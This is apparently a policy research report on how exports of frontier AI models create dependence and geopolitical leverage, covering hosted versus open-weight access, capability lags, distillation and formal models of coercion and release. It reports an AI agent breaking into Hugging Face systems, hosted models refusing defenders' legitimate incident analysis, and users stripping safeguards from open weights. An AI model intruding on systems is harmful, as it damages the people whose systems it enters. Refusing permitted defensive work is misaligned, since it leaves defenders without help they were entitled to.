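# Effects of frontier AI exports on international stability: how foreign demand for competing models could shift geopolitical influence

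## What it means to export a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Such models write programs, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks unaided. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, place the leading developers in the United States and China, which together control about ninety per cent of the computing power used for these models. The cost of training at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. The United States and China are therefore the main exporter states, meaning states whose firms supply frontier models abroad. Nearly every other state is an importer state, meaning one that relies on models built elsewhere.

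The word "export" covers very different transactions. A hospital may pay for answers from a model running in another country, a university may download a model free of charge, and a government may buy a data centre with the models already running in it. The supplier's ability to monitor, change or withdraw the model afterwards differs in each case.

### Hosted access

Under hosted access, the model stays and runs on the computers of its supplier or of a cloud firm that resells it. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

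How much the supplier sees depends on the contract. Anthropic keeps customers' requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. For customers whose privacy duties make this difficult, it is phasing in an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI may hold similar data in its abuse-monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days. OpenAI has also tested a system that would send it only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If the customer buys through a reseller, the reseller may hold the data instead. Under one setting of Amazon's cloud service, Amazon may keep the data and the model's maker does not receive it, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

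The supplier also decides which version each customer gets. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is sold mainly to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic can also retire a version, though it has said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027.

An exporter can withdraw a model by doing little more than closing the customer's account. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended a ban on customers in China and other excluded regions to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms headquartered in those regions. Governments can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026, a US licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide.

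### Open weights

An open-weight model reaches the user as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that this gives users a dependable base that no provider can change. It also warns that once the file is public, the supplier can no longer monitor private use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its built-in safeguards.

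Running such a file is harder than downloading it. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, and according to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run them. Many importers will instead rent the model from a company that owns such hardware. This is also hosted access, but many companies can host the identical model, so a customer dropped by one can move to another. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering Kimi K3 when Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15 per million tokens.

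Moonshot keeps some legal control over the larger hosts. The Kimi K3 licence requires a firm that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. This requirement does not apply to a ministry that runs its own copy, and Moonshot would have to go to court to enforce it against a host that ignored it.

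A supplier that has published the weights of earlier models can still withhold those of the next. Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, sells its new Qwen4-Max only as hosted access. A firm can also sell hosted access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026 as a hosted service, with the weights to follow by 4 November.

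### The whole stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that make up an AI service: chips, data centres and cloud, models, and applications. Some exports bundle several layers. One example is Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft's plans included data centres.

Both the supplier and the host country have some control over a package like this. A supplier that operates the data centre can see its traffic and switch off the service, and the supplier's government can refuse the next shipment of chips. But the host country has the data centre on its territory. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics for an article on American AI exports in the last months of the Biden administration. It described the fear that a host state with physical access could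 steal the model's weights, or seize the whole site if it thought a major breakthrough was near. Chips already delivered would also stay in the host country if relations broke down.

### Who supplies the models, and how far apart they are

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in November 2026, all available only as hosted services. Among Chinese firms, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu (Z.ai) have concentrated on open weights. An importer's choice is therefore often between a hosted American model and a downloadable Chinese one, although China's Qwen4-Max is closed and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. The division may blur further. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* pointed out in March 2026 that both governments' AI action plans call for open models, which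 is a change of course for the United States.

Analysts usually state the gap between open and closed models in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index on the day its weights became public, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. By this method, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and gets similar figures. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI likens the four-month gap to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

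Other tests show a longer lag for open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in an evaluation that included tests it had kept from developers. It later found Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly level with a model OpenAI had released the previous December. Developers can tune a model to questions they have read, so public scores probably overstate the open models' abilities somewhat. Three to four months looks like the low end of the range, and six to eight is a reasonable guess for work unlike any public test.

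The ranking also changes quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. By late November, the firm had changed its method, the American labs had shipped new models, and Kimi scored 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months. Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese labs, and American firms are making distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder.

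A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in what models can do. The clearest case is cybersecurity, where UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026 (down from 6 to 10 in 2025) and Epoch AI measured 6 to 7 months in October. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so an ordinary foreign customer would have got less help from them than the testers did.

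### From exports to stability

The idea that exports of frontier models affect relations between states rests on five claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. A leading model spreads abroad, or its supplier or the supplier's government withholds it.
2. Foreign users choose that model or a competitor.
3. Use creates dependence.
4. Dependence gives the supplier state influence.
5. The shift in influence makes international relations more stable, or less.

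A health ministry in a mid-sized country that wants a model to draft letters and search case files can buy hosted access to Claude Fable 5.2 or download Kimi K3. If it sends two billion tokens a month and gets back 500 million, Fable 5.2 costs $36,000 a month at list prices, and a commercial host of Kimi K3 would charge $13,500. Running Kimi K3 privately on 64 rented accelerators takes about 46,000 chip-hours a month, so unless a chip-hour cost less than 80 cents, the ministry would be paying more than it would for the American model in exchange for control.

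If the ministry buys the American model, usage statistics count it as an American customer, but they do not show whether it depends on Anthropic. Dependence is the loss an importer would suffer if the supplier withdrew and the importer switched to the best alternative model. For drafting letters, Kimi K3 is probably good enough, so the loss would be mostly switching cost, which is the money, time and quality a user loses by changing supplier. If the country's cyber defence agency used the same model at the same price to look for flaws in government software, its loss could be severe, because Kimi K3, the best downloadable alternative, failed at the hardest part of that work in tests. Showing dependence therefore requires knowing both the task and the best alternative.

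Dependence does not guarantee influence either. Leverage means the concessions a supplier state can win by offering access or threatening to withdraw it. A threat works only if the government can direct a private firm and the importer believes the government would accept the lost sales and the offence to other customers. If the ministry had downloaded Kimi K3, Beijing could threaten only to withhold later versions. The importer may also respond with sovereign AI, an effort to control some or all of the models, computing power and data it relies on. Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle powers can run models at home but cannot train them at the leaders' pace.

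Exporting a model may bring a country influence even if foreign users don't come to depend on that country. CSET treats open models as a source of soft power, and some of the advocates whom the Carnegie Endowment describes expect AI systems to spread their makers' political values to billions of users. If so, a downloaded model might still win influence for China even though nobody can recall it. Testing this would require evidence of what users absorb, which download counts and contract terms cannot provide.

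The main American policy camps focus on different parts of the AI supply chain. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters of control want to keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies because they expect sudden breakthroughs and fear theft and misuse. Supporters of diffusion expect buyers that Washington turns away to go to Chinese suppliers, and think high switching costs in cloud services and applications will favor the first suppliers to enter a market. A middle camp wants to trade access for concessions, which works only if buyers depend on American technology.

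The whole chain can be unlikely even if each of its five claims is likely. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

The effects at issue are indirect, meaning they result from other actors' reactions rather than from use of the model itself. A criminal who uses an exported model to break into a bank produces a direct effect. An indirect effect occurs if Washington blocks a sale, the buyer turns to a Chinese firm, and that firm's revenue pays for a stronger model, even though the buyer never used the American one. Indirect effects are hard to identify because firms and governments react to many things at once. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Saudi Arabia, which faced American limits on its chip purchases, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu.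 The limits may have prompted these moves, but Saudi Arabia may equally have wanted a stake on both sides whatever Washington did, and we can't tell which from the order of events.

### Stability and advantage

International stability means a low risk that rivalry between states leads to crisis, coercion or war. It is easy to confuse with one state's advantage because much of the policy writing comes from people advising one of the rivals. CSET, for example, is arguing about American advantage when it recommends stronger support for open American models to counter Chinese influence. A larger American share of foreign users might calm the rivalry or alarm Beijing into taking more risks.

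Exporting AI can increase a country's influence while reducing international stability. Supporters of export controls warn that exporting chips and model weights could turn a two-way race into one with three or four competitors, each with less room for safety testing. On that view, a sale that wins a customer for the United States could still make the world more dangerous. An exporting state could also extract a concession by threatening to cut off another country's ministry that depends on its model. The exporter would gain an advantage through coercion, one of the outcomes stability is supposed to make unlikely.

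## Theory: how foreign dependence on a supplier becomes influence

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how a state can turn ordinary trade into power over its customers in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which discusses Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe. He defined a country's dependence as the part of its welfare that its trading partners could take away. A large state can steer trade towards smaller partners until losing that trade would hurt them badly, and then make demands.

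Hirschman denied that a country needs subsidies to gain influence through trade. Any trade that leaves the smaller country better off than its next best option gives the larger one something to withdraw. Some readers thought his book was about buying influence with subsidies, because Germany paid its eastern suppliers more than the world price. By Hirschman's reasoning, an AI exporter needs a model that is clearly better for the buyer's purposes than the buyer's next choice, but it doesn't need to offer free downloads or cut prices.

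### What a withdrawal would cost

Suppose a leading model is worth 100 a year to an importer, net of its price. (The numbers are illustrative.) The best rival is worth 70, and switching has a one-time cost of 10. If the supplier withdraws the model, the importer loses 40 in the first year and 30 in every year after that. It has no reason to accept a demand that would cause a larger loss. Now suppose the rival improves until it is worth 95. The loss from a withdrawal falls to 15 in the first year and 5 in each later year, even though nobody has switched and the usage statistics look the same.

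Those sums assume an orderly withdrawal. A sudden one could stop services that people rely on, so suppose the disruption would cause the importer a loss of 300. Each year the importer can choose the leading model, worth 100 minus 300 times the probability of a cut-off, or a rival worth 70 with no such risk. Ignoring switching costs, it should prefer the rival if the yearly probability of a cut-off exceeds 10%. If the rival were worth 95, the threshold would be 1.7%.

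| Value of the best rival | Loss in first year | Loss in later years | Yearly cut-off risk above which the rival is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 10% |
| 95 | 15 | 5 | 1.7% |

The rival supplier may also cut off access suddenly. If a cut-off by either supplier would do the same damage, only the difference between the two risks matters. An importer that estimates the annual risk of a cut-off at 12% for the American supplier and 4% for the Chinese one should stay with the American model if the rival model is worth 70 and switch if it is worth 95.

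If the importer keeps a tested fallback that reduces the disruption from 300 to 50, it should tolerate a cut-off risk of up to 60% before giving up the better model. The supplier keeps a customer it might otherwise have lost, but its threat to cut off access gives it much less influence. Customers' contingency plans should therefore appeal to a supplier that wants sales but not to a government that wants leverage.

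### Cutting off and watching

Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of trading countries. Farrell and Newman (2019) applied the argument to networks. Large networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most of the money, goods or information passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut adversaries out of the network (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in a "contained" system. Containment is important for AI because users who can leave the network for a good substitute aren't contained.

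A state that owns a network's hub can use it for influence only if its domestic institutions let it give orders to the firms running the hub. Farrell and Newman tested this by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could watch the traffic and cut countries off if they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make the hub firms hand over information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that those firms exclude another state.

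Hosted AI looked like the internet case until the US licensing order of June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that access to leading models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. A government could also use the logs that suppliers keep for safety monitoring to watch foreign users, though national law and the contract determine whether it could lawfully obtain a foreign ministry's requests. If the importer downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, the producing state can neither cut off access nor monitor use in these ways.

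Farrell and Newman expect imbalances in networks to last, contrary to the liberal view of interdependence, whose best-known proponents are Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. On the liberal view, networks have several possible hubs, dependence is mutual, and imbalances even out as others fill the gaps. Nye also thought that entanglement calms rivalry, because states are slower to attack systems they use themselves.

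So far, the market for models fits the liberal view better than the market for chips does. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the AI stack with an index that Hirschman helped to invent, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would produce, and cloud services score 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all. Akimitsu adds that the danger in these upstream layers is losing the input, because each input is such a small part of the final cost that a higher price would barely matter.

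These figures probably understate the power of states over models. The index counts firms, and a government can give the same order to every firm in its jurisdiction. If six of nine equal firms were American and three Chinese, the index would be about 1,100 by firm but 5,600 by country. The index also combines every kind of use, and concentration is likely to be higher than the average in the tasks that matter most for security.

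### Which dependence deserves a government's attention

No government can worry about every import. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a rule for choosing, in the form of a product:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the economic or military usefulness of the asset. An externality is a cost or benefit that firms and military units ignore when they act alone. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one nation and not its rivals. The three terms are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic.

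Dependency is one kind of externality, because a firm that buys from a concentrated foreign supplier ignores what a cut-off would do to the rest of the country. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's supply, until the British blockade stopped the shipments. Ding and Dafoe limit this logic to things a state must keep buying. Hosted access to a model fits, since the customer needs it every day, while a downloaded model fits only if the importer wants the next version.

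When Ding and Dafoe applied the framework to AI, they judged that dependency had received a disproportionate share of attention. They thought the bigger issue was infrastructure, meaning technology that firms adopt too slowly because its benefits spread across the whole economy. The two concerns can conflict, as they did when Churchill had to choose a fuel for the Royal Navy. Oil-burning ships were faster and had a longer range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import the oil. Similarly, a country that refuses a foreign model for fear of losing it later gives up its benefits now. Ding and Dafoe wrote this in 2021, before hosted models became everyday tools, and dependency deserves more attention now than it did then.

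A government that defines a strategic industry too broadly can block alternatives to its main foreign supplier. In 1986 the United States labelled the whole machine-tool industry strategic, although many standard tools had plenty of makers, and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were starting to reduce American reliance on Japan. An importer that restricts all foreign AI could likewise shut out a rival supplier that would have reduced its dependence.

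### A formal model of coercion

In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman later looked back critically on his 1945 book, which had concentrated on how a stronger state can manipulate unequal trade and left open how the weaker state responds. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the actions of both. Governments first set policies for their own firms, such as subsidies for a home supplier or limits on a foreign one. Then, before production takes place, a dominant power, the hegemon, makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer to accept its demands or lose access to its product.

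A firm accepts if it is at least as well off as it would be without the hegemon's product:

value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access

Clayton and colleagues measure the hegemon's power as the gap between the two values before it makes any demands, calculated as the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second. In the invented example, this is 0.36 when the rival is worth 70 and 0.05 when it is worth 95. The hegemon can widen the gap by improving its own product or making the alternative worse. In the model it does both, and it pushes foreign firms to use its service more than would be best for the world.

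Power also rises steeply as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. If it controls a share ω of the foreign versions of an input and then withholds them, the price of the foreign basket rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. For goods, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6, so withholding raises the price by 46% if the hegemon controls 85% of the supply and by 82% if it controls 95%. For financial services they set σ at 1.78, and withholding multiplies the price by about 11 and 47 at the same two shares. The last few independent suppliers therefore limit the damage far more than their size suggests. The full formula also includes domestic alternatives, which reduce the damage.

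The hegemon takes everything above the value of the importer's alternative, so the importer in the invented example ends up with 70 however good the leading model is. It can do better only by improving that alternative. In the theoretical model, a home service gets better as more domestic firms use it, so every firm that uses the foreign service holds the home one back. Each country's best policy is then to ban the foreign service and subsidise its own. When every country does this, the world splits into separate systems, and all countries do worse than they would with neither coercion nor defence against it. Europe made a milder version of this choice when it built its own satellite navigation system.

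Such a complete split follows from extreme assumptions, and in the general version of the model Clayton and colleagues find only a tendency towards one. They also find a way for both sides to avoid it. If the supplier binds itself to demand no more than 10 a year from the importer in the example, the importer keeps 90, which is better than 70, and stays. The supplier gets 10 instead of nothing. The hard part is making the promise believable. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, but a government that can issue a licensing order overnight may struggle to convince importers that it will honour them.

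The paper's estimates are for 2019 and cover finance and traded goods, but not AI. American power over other countries came largely from finance, where the United States and its allies often supplied more than 80 or 90% of what a country imported. Chinese power came almost entirely from manufacturing. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much security by diversifying a few key inputs, with little overall fragmentation.

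AI may create less pressure than payments do to settle on a single system. A payment system becomes more useful to each bank as other banks join, but a model doesn't get better at searching one ministry's files because another ministry uses it. For small states, the alternative to their current supplier is also usually someone else's open weights rather than a home-built model. Diversifying is therefore cheaper for them than it was for Europe, which built its own satellites, but it brings in a second foreign supplier.

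### Influence without a threat

Exports can strengthen a supplier state even if it never threatens anyone. The simplest way is through revenue, because foreign sales help pay for the next model. If a firm doubled its sales through exports and spent the same share of them on training, the extra money would cover between seven and twelve months of growth in training costs at the current rate. That is useful when the best open models trail by only months. Hosted models benefit more than open ones, which other companies can also sell. When seven companies sell Kimi K3, Moonshot collects directly only from its own customers and from any licences it negotiates.

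Habits also make switching harder, because a programmer who has built tools around one model must rebuild and test them to change supplier. If this raised the switching cost in the example from 10 to 40, a withdrawal would cost the importer 70 in the first year. But shared technical standards can make leaving easier. Many hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so software written for OpenAI's models can often call a competitor's with small changes. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that whoever controls the infrastructure can shape which standards win, and that open weights make the market for models more contestable without removing reliance on chips and large clouds.

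A great power can also use standards and habits against a rival's technology. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* whether Washington should press foreign firms or foreign governments to get a small European country to drop equipment from China's Huawei. They assume that the equipment is more useful to each firm when others in the country use it too. Each firm considers only its own loss from giving it up, but its departure makes the equipment less useful to the rest, so the next firm is easier to persuade. A government would consider the combined loss, so pressing firms one at a time can be easier than pressing the government.

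Pressing the government makes more sense when the firms that depend on the hegemon are not the ones using the rival's product. If a country's banks run on American cloud services while its universities build on Chinese open models, Washington has little to withhold from the universities, but it could threaten the banks' access and leave the government to deal with the universities. For importers of open models, this seems a more realistic danger than losing the models themselves.

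*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models a quieter approach, in which a state arranges incentives so that another country's own firms and citizens ask for the policy the state wants. Installed standards and certified exporters give the state leverage that builds over time and lasts after it stops spending. Once the target government notices, it starts to resist more and more. The paper simulates 972 designs but does not fit the model to historical cases, so it is best read as a tool for thinking. One implication is that a government that openly describes its exports of AI models as instruments of influence helps importers notice.

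The last route is data. Ding and Dafoe describe a loop at companies such as Facebook and Amazon, where more users bring more data, which improves the models, and better models attract more users. The loop looks weaker for exported frontier models. A supplier that deletes a business customer's requests soon after receiving them cannot learn much from them later, and a copy of Kimi K3 on a ministry's own computers sends no data back to Moonshot.

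### Distillation works against the exporter

Selling a model also helps competitors copy it, because a developer can collect the answers it needs for distillation through ordinary customer accounts, without stealing any weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

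These accusations come from companies with an interest in tighter rules on Chinese rivals. They are also evidence about access, which doesn't establish how much the rival models improved. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that improvement, since a small set of well-chosen questions can improve a model more than a large, careless set. Chinese developers also do their own research, and no public evidence shows how much of their progress came from that research and how much from the exchanges.

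If distillation works well, the exporter loses leverage over every importer, including those that have never bought the rival's model. If it raises the rival in the example from 70 to 95, the supplier's yearly leverage over each importer falls from 30 to 5. Wide sales then create more dependent customers but make each one less dependent. The leader can stay ahead by releasing better models faster than rivals can learn from the old ones, but that costs money.

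Refusing to sell to a rival's country is a weak defence against distillation. Anthropic already barred customers in China when the exchanges it complained of took place, and a developer can use accounts opened elsewhere. Offering a model to the public anywhere therefore carries a risk of distillation, and exporting adds to that risk mainly by making disguised customers harder to spot. Stricter identity checks and usage limits would help, but they would also burden honest foreign customers, who might come to think their own access was less secure.

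### Threats cost the exporter's own firms

In their model of coercion, Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon threatens firms one at a time and that each firm is tiny, so cutting one off affects nothing else and the hegemon loses nothing. That is a reasonable simplification for a single bank that breaks a sanction, but it fits badly when a government cuts off a whole country from an AI model, because the exporting firm loses the sales and every other customer sees it happen.

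Suppose the supplier in the example earns a profit of 20 a year from each of fifty similar importers, or 1,000 in all. Cutting off one of them costs it 20. But if the other 49 then raise their estimate of the yearly risk of a cut-off from 2% to 12%, which is past the 10% threshold, they should move to the rival, and the supplier loses the whole 1,000. If the rival were worth 95, a risk of 2% would already have been too high, and most of them would have left before any threat. So a supplier with a small lead has little leverage, and it loses its customers at the first sign that it might use that leverage.

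This objection has two replies. A successful threat causes no direct loss of sales, because nobody is cut off. And the government may be more willing to act than the firm, because the firm is the one that loses the sales. The June 2026 suspension is some evidence for the second point, since Washington went ahead at the expense of an American company. But the stated reason was cybersecurity, and the order wasn't a bargaining move against any importer. It showed that the government could cut off foreign users, but it gives little evidence about whether threatening to do so would win concessions. Driving away customers also reduces the revenue that keeps the country's models ahead, so the government can't ignore the lost sales for long.

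The United States also has the most leverage over friendly countries, where using it is most awkward. American developers already refuse Chinese customers, so Washington has almost no model access to withdraw from its main rival, and the importers that do depend on American models are mostly friends. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and applied them to European firms, France's finance minister objected that it was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Allies' objections matter in practice because, as Farrell and Newman found, Washington needed their agreement to cut countries out of financial messaging.

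Some importers can threaten to retaliate. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the layer that scored 10,000 on Akimitsu's index. If the United States withheld models from the Netherlands, it would invite retaliation involving machines it cannot replace. China similarly dominates the supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, which scores about 9,800. Most importers have nothing comparable to withhold, so their best protection is a rival model worth 95.

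## Formal models: does spreading or withholding a model make the world more stable?

A strong rival AI model protects importers from coercion, but criminals, spies and hostile armed forces can use it too, and formal models of coercion leave those users out. Other formal models examine who gains when a laboratory releases an AI model, or how a trailing state behaves as its gap with the leader widens or narrows. Because their conclusions follow strictly from their assumptions, evaluating each one requires identifying the assumption that produces its result and checking whether anyone has measured it.

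### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalises this point by considering a laboratory that already has a dual-use model, meaning one that helps both attackers and defenders, and must decide how to release it. If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for an adequate substitute. The adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. The defenders, many scattered organisations and volunteers who protect software and networks, often lack those routes.

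Each group finds its substitute at a random time, at a constant yearly rate λ. The chance that a group has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits for a substitute are about 13 and 17 months. Withholding favours adversaries if and only if their rate is higher than defenders'. Commey measures the advantage by adding up each group's years of access, with later years weighted less. At the baseline rates, adversaries have a substitute for 73% of that weighted time and defenders for 67%.

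Release gives everyone the model at once, but it adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute by then anyway. The capability that release adds for a group after t years is therefore

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Suppose q is 1 for both. After one year, 61% of adversaries would have had a substitute without the release, so it adds 0.39 of full capability to them. Only 50% of defenders would have had one, so it adds 0.50 to them.

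In Commey's own baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). Release adds more to adversaries during the first seven months, but the one-year gains are 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries. Two officials could therefore accept the same figures and disagree about who gains more if one is worried about the next six months and the other is planning for the next two years.

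The ranking also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With annual rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release raises the probability of having a model after a year by 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. These rates might describe an isolated armed group facing governments that already buy several good models. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, gain the most from release in any version of the calculation, because they have almost no chance of finding a substitute without it.

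### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, which is hosted or otherwise gated
- a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model early and the laboratory later publishes the weights
- immediate open weights with default safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

The score for each is its discounted benefits minus its discounted harm, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as those from weights that the laboratory can't recall. All the baseline scores are negative, so the one closest to zero is best. Commey then recalculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

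| Policy | Baseline score | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

No policy is best for every combination of inputs, because different inputs favor different policies. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The share of combinations where it is best falls from 25.3% to 12.9% when adversaries substitute faster, and from 31.5% to 6.5% when wider access brings greater everyday benefits, such as privacy and local control.

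The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose. Moving from narrow to wide ranges raises the share for controlled access from 7.7% to 32.3%. The 44% share for open weights with safeguards is therefore not the probability that it is the right policy.

The defender-first window matters for exports because a supplier state could offer one to its allies. It gives a head start only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

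μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' deployment rate, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate and τ is the length of the window. At the baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years and the chance is 72%. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and adversaries substitute at a rate of 4, a one-year window works 11% of the time, and no window, however long, would do better than one in nine. Giving an allied ministry early access therefore achieves little if it takes two years to patch its systems.

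### What the release model leaves out

Commey treats adversaries that already have a substitute as a separate case. Withholding a model then takes nothing away from the adversary but deprives defenders, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss to make up for that. This may be the usual situation between the United States and China for routine work, but in mid-2026 it was not the situation for the hardest cyberattacks, at which Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models. The rate of substitution therefore has to be estimated separately for each task.

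Commey's formal model also fixes the rates at which adversaries and defenders find substitutes, but withholding an AI model might raise both rates by sending revenue to a rival developer. If the adversaries' rate rose from 0.95 to 1.5, their chance of having a substitute within a year of being refused the AI model would rise from 61% to 78%. Commey leaves this kind of reaction to future work, although it is probably the most important one for exports.

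Commey says the baseline values are illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured. They include the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute, the time defenders need, and the harm done by attackers who could act only if the model were released publicly. Measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones compare release dates, so they don't show when a particular agency or hospital could run a comparable model.

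An incident in July 2026 bears on another of the six, the chance that a supplier's safeguards block legitimate defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later said that one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused requests that contained real attack code. The staff finished the work by running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A foreign defender with only hosted access might have been unable to finish, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

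The score covers harm and benefit, and war is not part of it. No state in Commey's model reacts to falling behind.

### How a narrowing gap changes caution

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models that reaction. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully, such as a new kind of autonomous weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Each state then chooses whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that knows more than a version requires can deploy that version more safely, and at level 3 it can win without risk.

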